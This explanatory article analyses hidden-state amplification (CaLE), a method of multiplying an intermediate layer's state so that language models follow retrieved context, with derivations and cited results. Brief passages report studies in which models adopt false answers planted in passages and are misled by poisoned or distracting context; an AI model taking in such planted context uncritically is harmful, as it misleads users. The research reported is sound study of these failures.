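# Amplifying hidden states at inference time to make language models use their context

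## Context, memory and the hidden state that is multiplied

Large language models draw their answers from the text in the prompt and from facts stored in their weights during training. Many applications depend on the model using the prompt. In retrieval-augmented generation, for example, a search system adds documents to the prompt so that the model can answer from recent or private material. Sometimes the model ignores the document and gives the answer it memorised. Hidden-state amplification is one remedy. During inference, a few lines of code multiply the model's hidden state at one layer by a constant greater than one, without changing the weights.

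The prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" tests for the error. The first sentence is false, but a model that follows its prompt continues with "Google", while one that answers from training continues with "Apple". The same error does more damage when the prompt is true and useful. Shi, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *IRCAN*, gave LLaMA-2-7B a sentence stating that India had overtaken China in population by 2023, then asked which country has the most people. The model answered "China".

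A model's parametric memory is the set of facts stored in its weights. A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt and parametric memory support different answers, and context-faithfulness is the degree to which answers follow the supplied text. Open models are still far from fully faithful. In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested four of them on passages in which a random name had replaced the true answer. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave only the passage's answer in 49.4% of cases and only the memorised answer in 33.7%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 36.7% for the passage's answer and 46.5% for the memorised one.

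Several things affect whether a model answers from its context or its memory. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) used prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London". Models gave the memorised answer more often for countries that were common in the training data, and larger models did so more than smaller ones (the largest had 2.8 billion parameters). In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) found that wording also has an effect. Qwen2.5-7B followed the claim that grass is purple 90% of the time when the prompt said it was "definitely" purple, and 14% of the time when the prompt attributed the claim to an unverified rumour.

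The problem may be minor outside short factual questions. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) had nine open-weight models write text from structured data, some of it counterfactual. The models were less faithful to the counterfactual data by about one percent of the rating scale, though the loss was three to four times larger in a different automatic judge's ratings of the same outputs.

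A perfectly faithful model repeats every mistake in the document, so anyone who amplifies a model's use of its context is relying on that context to be accurate. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured how often models adopt a false answer planted in a passage when the prompt also allows them to use their own knowledge. GPT-5.1 adopted 42.7% of the planted answers about events before its training cutoff and 92.0% of those about later events, where it had little knowledge to set against the passage. Each of these would count as a success on a faithfulness benchmark. Conversely, *Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch For LLMs?* (2024) found that popular methods for making models more factual caused a significant decline in context-faithfulness.

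### Layers, the residual stream and the logit lens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-2 XL, small by present standards, has 48 layers and uses vectors of 1,600 numbers.

Each layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer, which consists of several heads working in parallel, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It is the only way "Google" in the first sentence can affect the word that follows the final "by". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer, a small feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately and appears to hold much of the model's factual memory.

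Neither sublayer replaces the vector it receives. Each computes a new vector, its write, and adds it to the old one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. The value of the sum after layer l is the hidden state at that layer, hₗ. With aₗ for the attention write and mₗ for the MLP write,

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

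and, adding up the rest of the stack,

final hidden state = hₗ + all writes made after layer l.

Whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads and MLP neurons perform this cancellation.

Pre-norm models normalise the input to each sublayer but not the residual stream itself. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation; RMSNorm skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Both then apply learned weights to each entry. Multiplying the input by a positive constant leaves either method's output practically unchanged, because the division cancels the constant. No sublayer therefore receives a hidden state's length directly, but the length still affects the sum when a sublayer's output is added to the hidden state.

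After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by an output matrix. The result is one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities: if vₖ is the score of token k, its probability is

exp(vₖ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ).

Researchers can also apply these last steps to a hidden state from an intermediate layer. This technique, called the logit lens, gives a rough estimate of what the model would predict if the remaining layers contributed nothing. However, early layers often decode to nonsense, and a state can hold information that the output matrix does not reveal.

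The main study of amplification, *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025), starts from such a reading. It illustrates its method with the Google and Apple conflict, in which "Google" has the highest probability at layer 26 but "Apple" has the highest at the output. According to *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026), later layers typically sharpen an intermediate prediction and seldom replace it. But when they do replace the prompt's answer, the model had that answer in a usable form and lost it in the later layers.

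One response is early exit, which takes the answer at layer 26 and skips the later layers. This discards the useful part of what those layers compute along with the harmful part. Amplification keeps all the layers running and multiplies the hidden state to which the later layers add their outputs.

### The edit

Yuan and colleagues named their method Context-aware Layer Enhancement, or CaLE. In its main form, CaLE-A, it replaces the hidden state at one chosen layer by

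h′ₗ = α · hₗ, with α > 1,

and lets the model carry on from there. The constant α is the amplification factor. With α = 3, every entry of the vector triples: the vector becomes three times as long and points in the same direction as before. With α = 1 the model is unchanged.

The second form, CaLE-R, keeps hₗ as it is and adds it again after each of the next few layers:

h′ₖ = hₖ + hₗ, for k from l + 1 to l + n,

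where n is the number of layers that receive the extra copy. Both forms give the state at layer l more weight in the final sum, relative to the writes that come after it.

The word "context-aware" describes the choice of layer. The multiplication itself does not distinguish context from memory, so if the vector carries both "Google" and "Apple", both grow by the same factor. It also cannot add missing information. In *Selective Neuron Amplification*, Akhtar, Pahwa and Arora (2026) note that their method, which scales selected neurons by 1.5 to 3 times, cannot recover a relevant representation if the model does not hold one. This limit applies at least as strongly to multiplying the whole vector by a single constant. Amplification can only help when the chosen layer already favours the right answer, or comes close to favouring it.

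Such methods are often called "training-free" because they don't update the model's weights, but someone still has to choose the layer and the factor, and may use labelled examples to do so. In the supervised version of CaLE, Yuan and colleagues try the edit at each candidate layer on 500 questions with known answers and keep the layer that scores best. Their unsupervised version picks the layer where the model's states with and without the context differ most, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. This version needs no known answers, but someone still has to set the factor in advance.

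### How it differs from other interventions

Amplification is most similar to adding a steering vector, but it does not use a direction supplied by the researcher. Steering changes the hidden state h to h′ = h + αv, where v is a direction computed beforehand. Lou and colleagues, for example, compute v by averaging the hidden states for questions asked alone and subtracting the average for the same questions preceded by a conflicting passage. A positive α turns the hidden state towards v, a negative α turns it away, and α = 0 leaves it unchanged.

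Context-aware decoding works at the output. It runs the model with and without the document and exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores:

(1 + α) · logits with context − α · logits without context.

This method leaves the hidden states unchanged, so Yuan and colleagues could combine it with CaLE. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training, which requires data and computing time, and its effects last until someone restores the old weights. An activation edit ends when the code that makes it is switched off. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) argues on such grounds that steering activations should count as a separate form of model adaptation, alongside changing weights and changing prompts.

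### Where the idea came from

Researchers were scaling parts of models to settle knowledge conflicts before CaLE. Yu and colleagues looked for single attention heads that promote either the capital city the model memorised or the one given in the context. In Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 heads, they found one that promoted memorised answers. Multiplying its value vector by −0.7, which reverses and weakens its contribution, brought the share of in-context answers to 88%. Shi and colleagues worked at the level of neurons, identifying those that respond to context and multiplying their weights.

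Of the earlier methods, the one closest to CaLE came from Stoehr, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Scaling for Steering and Interpreting Language Models*. They attached multipliers to many places in a model at once, including the residual stream, and learned the values by gradient descent on prompts such as a false statement about Germany's capital followed by a question about it. CaLE was therefore not the first method to scale hidden states in a knowledge conflict. Scaling also uses far fewer numbers than steering vectors do. For a 19-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, with one edit per layer and token, Stoehr and colleagues count 912 multipliers, against 1,459,200 numbers for steering vectors in the same places. Their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and their tasks were synthetic.

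Yuan and colleagues presented CaLE at the ACL conference in July 2025. It replaces the 912 learned multipliers with one fixed constant, applied at one layer to make models use their context. They tested it on ordinary question-answering datasets with models of 3 to 9 billion parameters.

### The datasets and the score

Most results for CaLE are exact match (EM) scores, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. Scoring scripts commonly ignore capitals, punctuation and articles, but a correct answer that is worded differently still counts as wrong. Yuan and colleagues, who used five datasets, also report F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

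- **CounterFact** contains simple facts drawn from Wikidata. Yuan and colleagues put a paraphrase of the true fact before each question and left out the counterfactual edits that gave the dataset its name.
- **Natural Questions (NQ)** consists of real queries to Google's search engine. The context is a passage containing the answer, and the reference is a short answer, usually a name.
- **NQ-Swap** takes questions from NQ and puts a random entity in place of the answer in the passage. The reference is the substituted entity.
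- **SQuAD** has questions that annotators wrote about a Wikipedia paragraph, with a stretch of that paragraph as the answer.
- **StrategyQA** asks true-or-false questions that take several unstated steps of reasoning, with evidence paragraphs as context. Its score is plain accuracy.

Despite its name, this version of CounterFact uses true statements. A typical prompt states that Danielle Darrieux is a native French speaker and then asks for her mother tongue. The prompt can therefore conflict with the model's memory only where that memory is wrong. Yuan and colleagues split the questions into "known" ones, which a model answers correctly without the sentence, and "unknown" ones, which it does not. A gain on the unknown questions means that the model made better use of a true sentence. Of the five datasets, only NQ-Swap is designed to reproduce the Google and Apple case, and it is also the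 only one where a model scores points for a factually false answer.

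## What the multiplication changes in later layers

At first sight, multiplying a hidden state should do nothing at all. The next sublayer normalises its input, and normalisation cancels a constant factor. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, designed RMSNorm to have this property. The root mean square of αx is α times the root mean square of x, so for any positive α

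RMSNorm(αx) = γ ⊙ αx / (α · RMS(x)) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x) = RMSNorm(x),

where γ is the vector of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. LayerNorm cancels the factor too, because the mean and the standard deviation both grow by α. If the edit multiplies hₗ by 5, the attention sublayer of layer l + 1 receives the same numbers as before and makes the same write.

*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes a natural case of this insensitivity to scale. A few entries in the hidden state, called massive activations, grow hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest, usually at the first token, without disturbing later layers much.

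The edit works because the attention output a keeps its usual size, but the model adds it to a state that is now five times as long. The sum 5h + a points in a different direction from h + a, and normalisation preserves direction, so the MLP of layer l + 1 is the first sublayer whose input changes.

Residual streams also tend to grow longer with depth in unedited models, which has a similar effect. As Figliolia and Millidge (2026) explain in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, a pre-norm sublayer adds nearly the same vector to a short state as to a long one with the same direction, but this changes the long state's direction much less. They call pre-norm an "implicit inhibitor" for this reason. Amplification deliberately produces the same inhibition from a chosen layer onwards.

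### Dividing every later write by α

In an appendix, Yuan and colleagues follow the multiplied state through layer l + 1 and the layers above it. They note that α does not cancel once an unscaled write is added to the sum, and that the write is "relatively compressed". Dividing their equations by α gives an exact rule for this compression.

Number the sublayers after layer l in order, F₁, F₂ and so on, attention and MLP alternating. Let x be the edited residual stream. The edit sets x₀ = αhₗ, and each sublayer then adds its write:

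xᵢ = xᵢ₋₁ + Fᵢ(Norm(xᵢ₋₁)).

Now let g = x / α. It starts at g₀ = hₗ, the unedited state. Dividing the equation by α, and using Norm(αg) = Norm(g), gives

gᵢ = gᵢ₋₁ + (1/α) · Fᵢ(Norm(gᵢ₋₁)).

The model normalises x after the last layer, and Norm(x) = Norm(g), so the factor α also disappears from the output. The edited model therefore produces the same logits as a model that leaves hₗ unchanged and divides everything later layers add to it by α.

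The rule applies to each multiplied token separately, so if the edit multiplies only the last token's state, only that token's later writes shrink, and the earlier tokens go through the remaining layers as usual. Nothing from the lower layers can bypass the edit at a multiplied token, because a pre-norm model's output depends on those layers only through the hidden states at layer l. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang et al., 2026) checked this by transplanting hidden states between prompts at every layer of six models, and the resulting output distributions matched exactly.

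The rule is slightly inexact for two reasons. First, normalisers add a small constant ε under the square root to avoid division by zero, as in the formula in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025). After the edit, this constant acts as if it were ε/α², which hardly matters because ε is already tiny. Second, computers store these numbers with few digits, so adding an ordinary write to a much longer vector loses some of the write's last digits.

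The rule also holds only if writes stay the same size when the stream grows. Figliolia and Millidge consider a design that multiplies each write by the stream's current scale. In such a model, a constant factor would cancel everywhere, so the edit would have no effect.

### Consequences for the layer and the factor

With α = 5, everything the layers after l add to the hidden state counts for a fifth of its normal weight, and with α = 3 it counts for a third. The reduction applies to both useful and harmful additions.

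If the later writes themselves stayed the same, the edit would amount to taking a weighted average. The final hidden state equals hₗ plus the later writes, so

g at the end = hₗ + (1/α) · (later writes) = (1 − 1/α) · hₗ + (1/α) · (unedited final state).

At α = 5 the mixture is 80% layer l and 20% final state. The output matrix then reads the direction of this mixture.

The division suggests how amplification could preserve an answer that later layers would otherwise erase. Suppose the state at layer l contains a component c that supports "Google", and a later attention head cancels it by writing −c. After multiplication by 5, the stream contains 5c. Normalising the head's input removes this increase in scale, so the head still writes roughly −c, leaving about 4c in the stream. Figliolia and Millidge describe the same limitation in ordinary models, where a layer can match the length of the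 stream only on average across tokens, so its output is too small when one token's stream is unusually long.

Multiplying the hidden state weakens only the writes made by later layers. After the last layer there are none left, so the output does not change. Near the input, the edit weakens almost every computation that follows, and a large factor nearly disables the network. With a huge α on the token embeddings, the output in effect depends only on the current token's own vector. Elhage and colleagues analyse this case as a "zero-layer transformer". It can learn which words tend to follow which, but it cannot move information between tokens. Given the iPhone prompt, it would guess a word that often follows "by", without access to the sentence about Google or to the subject of the question.

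The effect also depends on the size of the later writes. According to *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), writes in Llama 3.1 70B drop sharply relative to the residual stream near the middle of the stack and stay small until the last few layers. An edit in the upper half of such a model therefore mostly reduces the relative size of writes that were already small, with the last few layers as the main exception. Similarly, multiplying the state of a token that already contains a massive activation should change little, because ordinary writes already barely change the direction of that state.

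A factor below one does the reverse. With α = 0.5, every later write counts double. This could suit a model that retrieves the context's answer in late layers, and a factor above one would make such a model worse. The post *interpreting GPT*, which introduced the logit lens, gives an example of late retrieval. It tests GPT-2 on a text that uses the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, so a model can predict the second "plasma" by copying the first. GPT-2 made the right prediction, but only in the very last layers. Amplifying an earlier layer would have weakened the writes that supplied the copied word, even though the method is meant to encourage copying from the prompt.

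As α becomes very large, the later writes lose all influence and g stays at hₗ. The output becomes the logit-lens prediction at layer l, so early exit, which Yuan and colleagues test as a rival method, is the limiting case of their own. The limit saves no computing time, since all the layers still run. The later layers can also no longer correct the prediction. In another example from *interpreting GPT*, the text breaks off after the "aut" of "autoregressive". The intermediate guess completes the word as "autoreceptor", and the later layers replace it with the right ending. With a very large factor at the layer of that guess, the model would print "autoreceptor".

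### A two-answer example

In a toy model with a vocabulary of two words, the first entry of each vector is the score for "Google", the context's answer, and the second is the score for "Apple", the memorised answer. The state at layer l is h = (2, 1), which favours "Google". The later layers together add (−1, 1.5), so the unedited sum is (1, 2.5) and the model answers "Apple".

Multiplying h by α gives the sum (2α − 1, α + 1.5). The two scores are equal at α = 2.5. The model answers "Apple" below that value and "Google" above it. The table gives Google's margin over Apple after RMSNorm (with all learned weights set to one) and the resulting softmax probability. The last column gives the probability without the final normalisation.

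| α | Sum before the final normalisation | Normalised margin | Probability of "Google" | Probability without final normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 2) | −1.41 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 1 | (1, 2.5) | −0.79 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 2.5 | (4, 4) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (5, 4.5) | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| 5 | (9, 6.5) | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| 10 | (19, 11.5) | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.999 |
| no limit | direction of (2, 1) | 0.63 | 0.65 | 1 |

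The answer changes to "Google" at a factor of 2.5, but the model never becomes confident in it. In this example, the probability of "Google" cannot exceed 0.65, the probability that the logit lens gives for the intermediate state at layer l. Amplification therefore differs from sharpening the output. Multiplying an intermediate state can change which answer is most probable, while multiplying the final logits by 5 would only make the leading answer more probable.

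Adding a third word shows why a moderate factor can do better than a very large one. Suppose the third word is filler, such as "the", with a score of 2.2 at layer l, and that the later layers subtract 3 from it. At layer l the filler leads Google by 2.2 to 2, so early exit would answer "the". The unedited model answers "Apple". With α = 5, the scores before normalisation are 9 for Google, 8 for the filler and 6.5 for Apple, so the model answers "Google". It does so for any factor between 2.5 and 10. In that range, the later layers have enough influence to suppress the filler but not enough to restore the memorised answer. The right answer therefore doesn't have to rank first at layer l, as long as the later layers suppress whatever ranks above it.

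### The later writes also change

The example keeps the later write fixed at (−1, 1.5), but in a real model only the first attention write after the edit, a, stays the same. The MLP that follows reads the direction of hₗ + a/α instead of hₗ + a, so its output may differ. Every later sublayer then reads a stream in which the earlier writes differ in both weight and content.

Computations that take several steps after layer l suffer most. Figliolia and Millidge expand a simplified network of three linear layers, without normalisation, into a sum of terms: the input itself, the input passed through one layer, through two, and through all three. Putting a factor of 1/α on every layer's write gives

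(I + W₃/α)(I + W₂/α)(I + W₁/α) x₀,

where x₀ is the input, W₁ to W₃ are the layers' weight matrices and I is the identity matrix, which passes the input on unchanged. Terms that pass through one layer shrink by α, terms that pass through two by α², and the term that passes through all three by α³. At α = 5 these terms keep 1/5, 1/25 and 1/125 of their size. A real transformer is not linear, so the powers are only a rough guide. Still, if one late layer retrieves a fact and a later one uses it, the second layer receives a weakened signal and its own write is then weakened again.

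Because MLPs and attention respond non-linearly, a changed input can also make a write larger or switch on a neuron that would have stayed off. The 1/α rule remains exact in such cases because it doesn't depend on what the sublayers compute from their new inputs. But the weighted average of two states becomes an approximation, as does any threshold calculated from the unedited model's writes. Such a threshold can help in choosing which factors to try, but finding out what the edited model answers requires running it.

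The edit might disturb a model's confidence through its effect on one group of neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) reports that some neurons in the last layer of LLaMA2 7B write mainly in directions that the output matrix maps close to zero. These writes favour no particular word, but they change the length of the stream, and so how much the final normalisation shrinks everything else. This greatly changes how spread out the probabilities are, with little effect on the ranking of the words. Baroni and colleagues found that comparable neurons in GPT-2 stop having an effect once the model has no LayerNorm, which fits this account. Amplification divides the writes of these neurons by α along with all the others, which weakens their control over the model's confidence and makes its probabilities less trustworthy than the unedited model's, even where its answers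 improve.

### Does the uncertainty go to zero?

Yuan and colleagues support their method with a theorem, Proposition 3.1. According to it, if the correct answer has the highest logit at layer l, conditional entropy at the output approaches zero as α grows. They compute conditional entropy as the average of −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. A model that always gives the correct answer a probability of 1 scores 0, and one that always gives it a probability of one half scores about 0.69.

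The proof splits the final logits into two parts. Write v for the logits that hₗ alone contributes and u for the contribution of the later writes. After the edit, the correct answer k leads a rival j by

α(vₖ − vⱼ) + (uₖ − uⱼ).

The first term grows without limit, and the proof treats the second as negligible. The softmax probability of the correct answer then approaches one.

A footnote justifies neglecting the second term on the grounds that α approaches zero, but in the proposition α approaches infinity. The term can still be neglected because the later sublayers receive normalised inputs. The size of what they add to the hidden state therefore stays bounded as α increases, while the first term grows.

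More seriously, the proof leaves out the final normalisation. Yuan and colleagues ignore it "for analytical simplicity", following Elhage and colleagues, who say that LayerNorm can be merged into the neighbouring weights only "up to a variable scaling". This scaling is harmless for many purposes because it multiplies all the logits by the same factor and so preserves their order, but it also changes the distances between them, which affect entropy. In this proof, the omitted scaling shrinks in proportion to 1/α, cancelling the growth on which the result depends.

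The form that Kamigaito, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use in *Diversity of Transformer Layers* keeps the normalisation in view. They write the logits as

output matrix × (s ⊙ sum of all writes),

where s is the scaling that the final RMSNorm applies to every part of the sum. For large α the sum is dominated by αhₗ, so s is close to γ / (α · RMS(hₗ)). Multiplied by s, the amplified state settles at γ ⊙ hₗ / RMS(hₗ), and the later writes go to zero. What remains is the logit lens at layer l. The corrected statement is

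as α → ∞, conditional entropy at the output → conditional entropy of the logit-lens prediction at layer l.

In the two-answer example, conditional entropy falls from 1.16 at α = 1 to a limit of 0.43 as α grows. In the last column of the table, the probability rises to one, as the proposition describes. A model with a final normalisation instead behaves like the second-to-last column.

Holding the final LayerNorm's scale fixed can cause large errors even for changes much smaller than multiplying the whole stream by 5, such as removing one attention head. Baroni and colleagues estimated how much each head in GPT-2 Small contributes directly to the logit of the correct next word, once with the scale held fixed and once with it recomputed after removing the head. The two estimates differed by about 49% of the average true effect.

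The original argument's ranking result still holds, with or without the final normalisation. If one word has the highest logit-lens score at layer l, a large enough factor makes it the model's answer. The corrected limit also implies that if the logit lens at layer l has a lower conditional entropy than the unedited output, a large enough α lowers the output's entropy, by an amount that approaches the difference between the two. This is a good reason to look for a layer whose predictions are better than the final ones, and Yuan and colleagues choose layers on that principle. But it does not guarantee an improvement at the factors of 3 and 5 that they use, because the later layers still contribute at those values and the result can be better than the limit, as with the filler word, or worse.

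The correction also keeps each question's effect on the average finite when the proposition's condition fails. Without the final normalisation, the entropy for a question whose correct answer ranks second at layer l would grow without limit, and a single such question would make the average do the same. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the correct answer may not rank first at a given layer, and give this as their reason for using a fixed, moderate factor.

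They also measured conditional entropy in Llama models on CounterFact. Information about the answer fell in the later layers without the edit and rose with it. The original proposition and the corrected one both predict this kind of improvement when the chosen layer is better than the last layer, so the measurement can't distinguish between them. Raising α much further and checking whether the entropy levels off at the value for layer l could.

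### Adding the state again: CaLE-R

CaLE-R reaches a similar result by adding a copy of hₗ after each of the next n layers. The first copy arrives after layer l + 1, which therefore runs exactly as usual. With w₁, w₂ and so on for the total writes of the layers after l, the stream becomes

- 2hₗ + w₁ after layer l + 1,
- 3hₗ + w₁ + w₂ after layer l + 2,
- (n + 1)hₗ + w₁ + … + wₙ after layer l + n.

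No further copies follow, so the final state is (n + 1)hₗ plus all the later writes. The final normalisation removes overall scale, so we can divide by n + 1, which gives hₗ plus the later writes at 1/(n + 1) of their weight. This is the final sum of CaLE-A with α = n + 1. If the later writes were fixed, the two methods would give identical answers. In the two-answer example, one copy matches α = 2 and leaves "Apple" ahead, while two copies match α = 3 and produce "Google".

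CaLE-R and CaLE-A differ in what the intermediate layers read. In CaLE-R with three copies, layer l + 1 reads an unaltered stream, layer l + 2 reads the earlier writes at half weight, layer l + 3 reads them at a third, and all the layers above read them at a quarter. CaLE-A with α = 4 applies the quarter weight from the MLP of layer l + 1 onward. CaLE-R therefore disturbs the first few layers less, and the writes that reach the final sum differ between the methods. Yuan and colleagues call CaLE-R equivalent to a particular value of α, but add that the later layers' contributions differ fundamentally between the two methods.

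The experiments amplified more strongly with CaLE-A than with CaLE-R. On CounterFact, CaLE-A used α = 5 and CaLE-R used three copies, equivalent to α = 4, so the later layers kept a fifth of their weight under CaLE-A and a quarter under CaLE-R. On the other datasets, CaLE-A used α = 3 and CaLE-R used one copy, equivalent to α = 2, so the later layers kept a third of their weight under CaLE-A and half under CaLE-R. When CaLE-A scores higher, the reason may be the stronger setting, the different way of applying the amplification, or both.

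Multiplying the final state just before the final normalisation changes nothing, but adding n copies of hₗ to it at that point would shift the output towards layer l. No sublayer would read the altered stream, so the later writes would be unchanged and the weighted average of hₗ and the final state would be exact. Anyone who had saved both vectors from one ordinary run could then calculate the next-token prediction for every value of n without running the layers again.

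## Deciding whether amplification suits the error

Amplification can correct a wrong answer when some layer already scores the context's answer above the wrong one and later layers reverse that order. The weighted average in the previous section gives a test for this. Suppose the context's answer leads the wrong answer by m at layer l and trails it by d in the unedited output. Both gaps use scores from before the final normalisation. If the later writes stayed fixed, the lead after the edit would be proportional to

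(1 − 1/α) · m − (1/α) · d,

which is positive when m is positive and α is greater than 1 + d/m.

In the Google and Apple example, the lead m is 1 and d is 1.5, so the answer changes at a factor of 2.5. If m were only 0.1, the answer would change at a factor of 16. The later layers would then keep a sixteenth of their weight, and most of their useful contribution would be lost. If the context's answer is behind at layer l, no factor above one helps, because the edit moves the output towards a state that also favours the wrong answer.

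### Three faults that can look the same

Amplification can help when a model wrongly answers "Apple" because it retrieved "Google" from the prompt but lost it in later layers. If the model never retrieved "Google", no layer favours that answer and amplification cannot supply it. If the prompt has several passages and the model took its answer from the wrong one, amplification strengthens the wrong answer.

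*CoRect* (2026) documents the loss in later layers. It used the logit lens to track the rank of the correct answer and found 154 cases where the answer surfaced in intermediate layers and then dropped. In another 128 cases, the answer stayed ranked first until the very end of the stack. In one example, the intermediate states strongly favoured the correct "111", but the model output "5".

Many context failures don't look like a right answer that the model found and then lost. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) sorted 2,588 wrong answers that four small models gave with the right passage in the prompt. For the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, 61% of these answers had no meaningful overlap with the passage, and another 24% were refusals. For the smallest, with 360 million, none overlapped. Some of these failures may still be losses, because the output text doesn't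 show whether the right answer appeared at some layer and then vanished. But for refusals, changing the prompt is probably worth trying before editing the hidden state.

An answer can also be missing because the layer is too early. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) transplanted hidden states between runs to locate the last layer at which a model has not yet retrieved its answer. This was layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 17 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 27 in Gemma-2-9B-it. One layer later, the logit lens gave the answer a probability above 0.4. At layer 10 of the Llama model, there would be no answer for an edit to strengthen, and the edit would weaken the layers that retrieve it.

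In some tasks the answer appears in the hidden states so late that amplification has few layers left in which to help. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that set one key to "apple" and another to "banana", with filler text after each, and then asked for the first key. When Qwen2.5-3B named a wrong candidate after 256 tokens of filler, a probe (a small classifier trained on hidden states) recovered the right value from the last layer in 74% of cases, but from a middle layer in only 8%. Guessing would give about 2%. Late attention sublayers tended to restore the right value and late MLPs to corrupt it, and multiplying an earlier hidden state would weaken both effects.

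Repeating the relevant fact was a simpler way to fix these errors. When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct key and value every 128 tokens, the same model went from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 at a distance of 1,024 tokens. They could choose the right fact because they already had the answer. A retrieval system doesn't have the answer, but it can at least put its highest-ranked passage next to the question.

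Wrong-passage errors depend heavily on how similar the passages are. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could find a numeric code among distracting sentences. Accuracy stayed at 100% when the numbers in the distractors had a different label, such as "backup code". When the distractors matched the evidence sentence except for the number, accuracy fell to between 0% and 7%. Part of that drop was inevitable because nothing in the wording marked the right sentence, and no change to a hidden state could supply that missing information.

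*The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces interference from distractors to attention heads that are largely distinct from the ones that retrieve the right passage. Blocking about ten of these heads per model from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the accuracy lost to distractors, averaged over four tasks, and largely preserved the benefit of useful context. Blocking the heads keeps the distracting material out of the residual stream, whereas amplification at a later layer would multiply it.

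Attention patterns can help distinguish the faults. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) sorts Pythia models' misses into three kinds: attention went to the wrong place, attention went to the right place but the heads wrote the wrong thing, or attention went to the right place but later layers lost the answer. Only the last kind is a natural candidate for amplification.

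### V-usable information

To compare layers across many questions, Yuan and colleagues use V-usable information. It measures how much a hidden state helps a given kind of reader to predict the answer, where a reader is any function that turns the state into probabilities over words and V is the set of readers allowed. For the hidden state hₗ and the answer Y,

I_V(hₗ → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | hₗ).

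The last term is the conditional entropy from the previous section, which is the average of −ln p for the best reader in V. H_V(Y) is the same average when the reader receives no hidden state. Yuan and colleagues use the logit lens as a fixed reader instead of searching for the best one.

A processing step cannot increase information by Shannon's standard measure, but it can increase usable information. An encrypted letter contains its whole message, but a reader without the key cannot use it until someone decrypts it. Similarly, a layer can turn a fact into a form that the logit lens can decode.

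The table works through one question with invented probabilities.

| State given to the reader | Probability of the correct answer | −ln p | V-usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Layer 20 | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.69 |
| Layer 26 | 0.8 | 0.22 | 2.08 |
| Last layer | 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.61 |

Usable information falls by 0.47 after layer 26, but the model still answers correctly unless a single other answer has all the remaining probability.

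Yuan and colleagues measured this quantity layer by layer on CounterFact, in models of similar size from different families and in Llama models of several sizes. Information about the answer rose over successive layers, then levelled off or fell. In the Llama models, it was generally higher at intermediate layers than at the last one. This pattern is their main reason for expecting an intermediate state to be worth amplifying.

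However, the curve does not show that lost information causes errors. According to their appendix, Yuan and colleagues measured it only on questions that the model answered correctly, and they took the model's own predicted token as the answer, so the answer always ranks first at the output. Where the curve falls, later layers made the model less confident in an answer it still gave, as in the last row of the table. The confidence-regulating neurons described in the previous section could cause this fall without favouring another answer. Early exit is better evidence because it gave more correct answers on CounterFact than the full model did.

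Results also depend on the method used to read information from the hidden states. In *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2024) also measured V-usable information, but they used probing tasks and found more context knowledge in the upper layers. However, when the prompt included irrelevant evidence as well, the models gradually forgot context knowledge held in their intermediate layers.

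*On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) compares three methods of reading answers from a model's hidden states, using factual questions given without any document. A failure counted as readable if the first token of the correct answer scored higher in the middle layers than the answers to similar questions. Between 23% and 42% of failures were readable with the logit lens, depending on the model. The other two methods, a corrected version of the lens and a trained probe, gave broadly similar rates but often identified different failures. Only 10% to 16% of failures were readable with all three methods. A probe trained on random labels also flagged 10% to 15%, so some of the readable answers are probably due to chance.

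Readable failures were also no easier to repair. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state so that the correct answer had as much support as it typically has when the model succeeds. They compared pairs of readable and unreadable failures in which the correct answer had trailed by a similar amount. In all eight models, the readable failures recovered less often, by 7 to 16 percentage points, though the difference was statistically clear in only five. The edit requires knowing the answer and works differently from amplification, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model is close to giving an answer just because the answer can be decoded.

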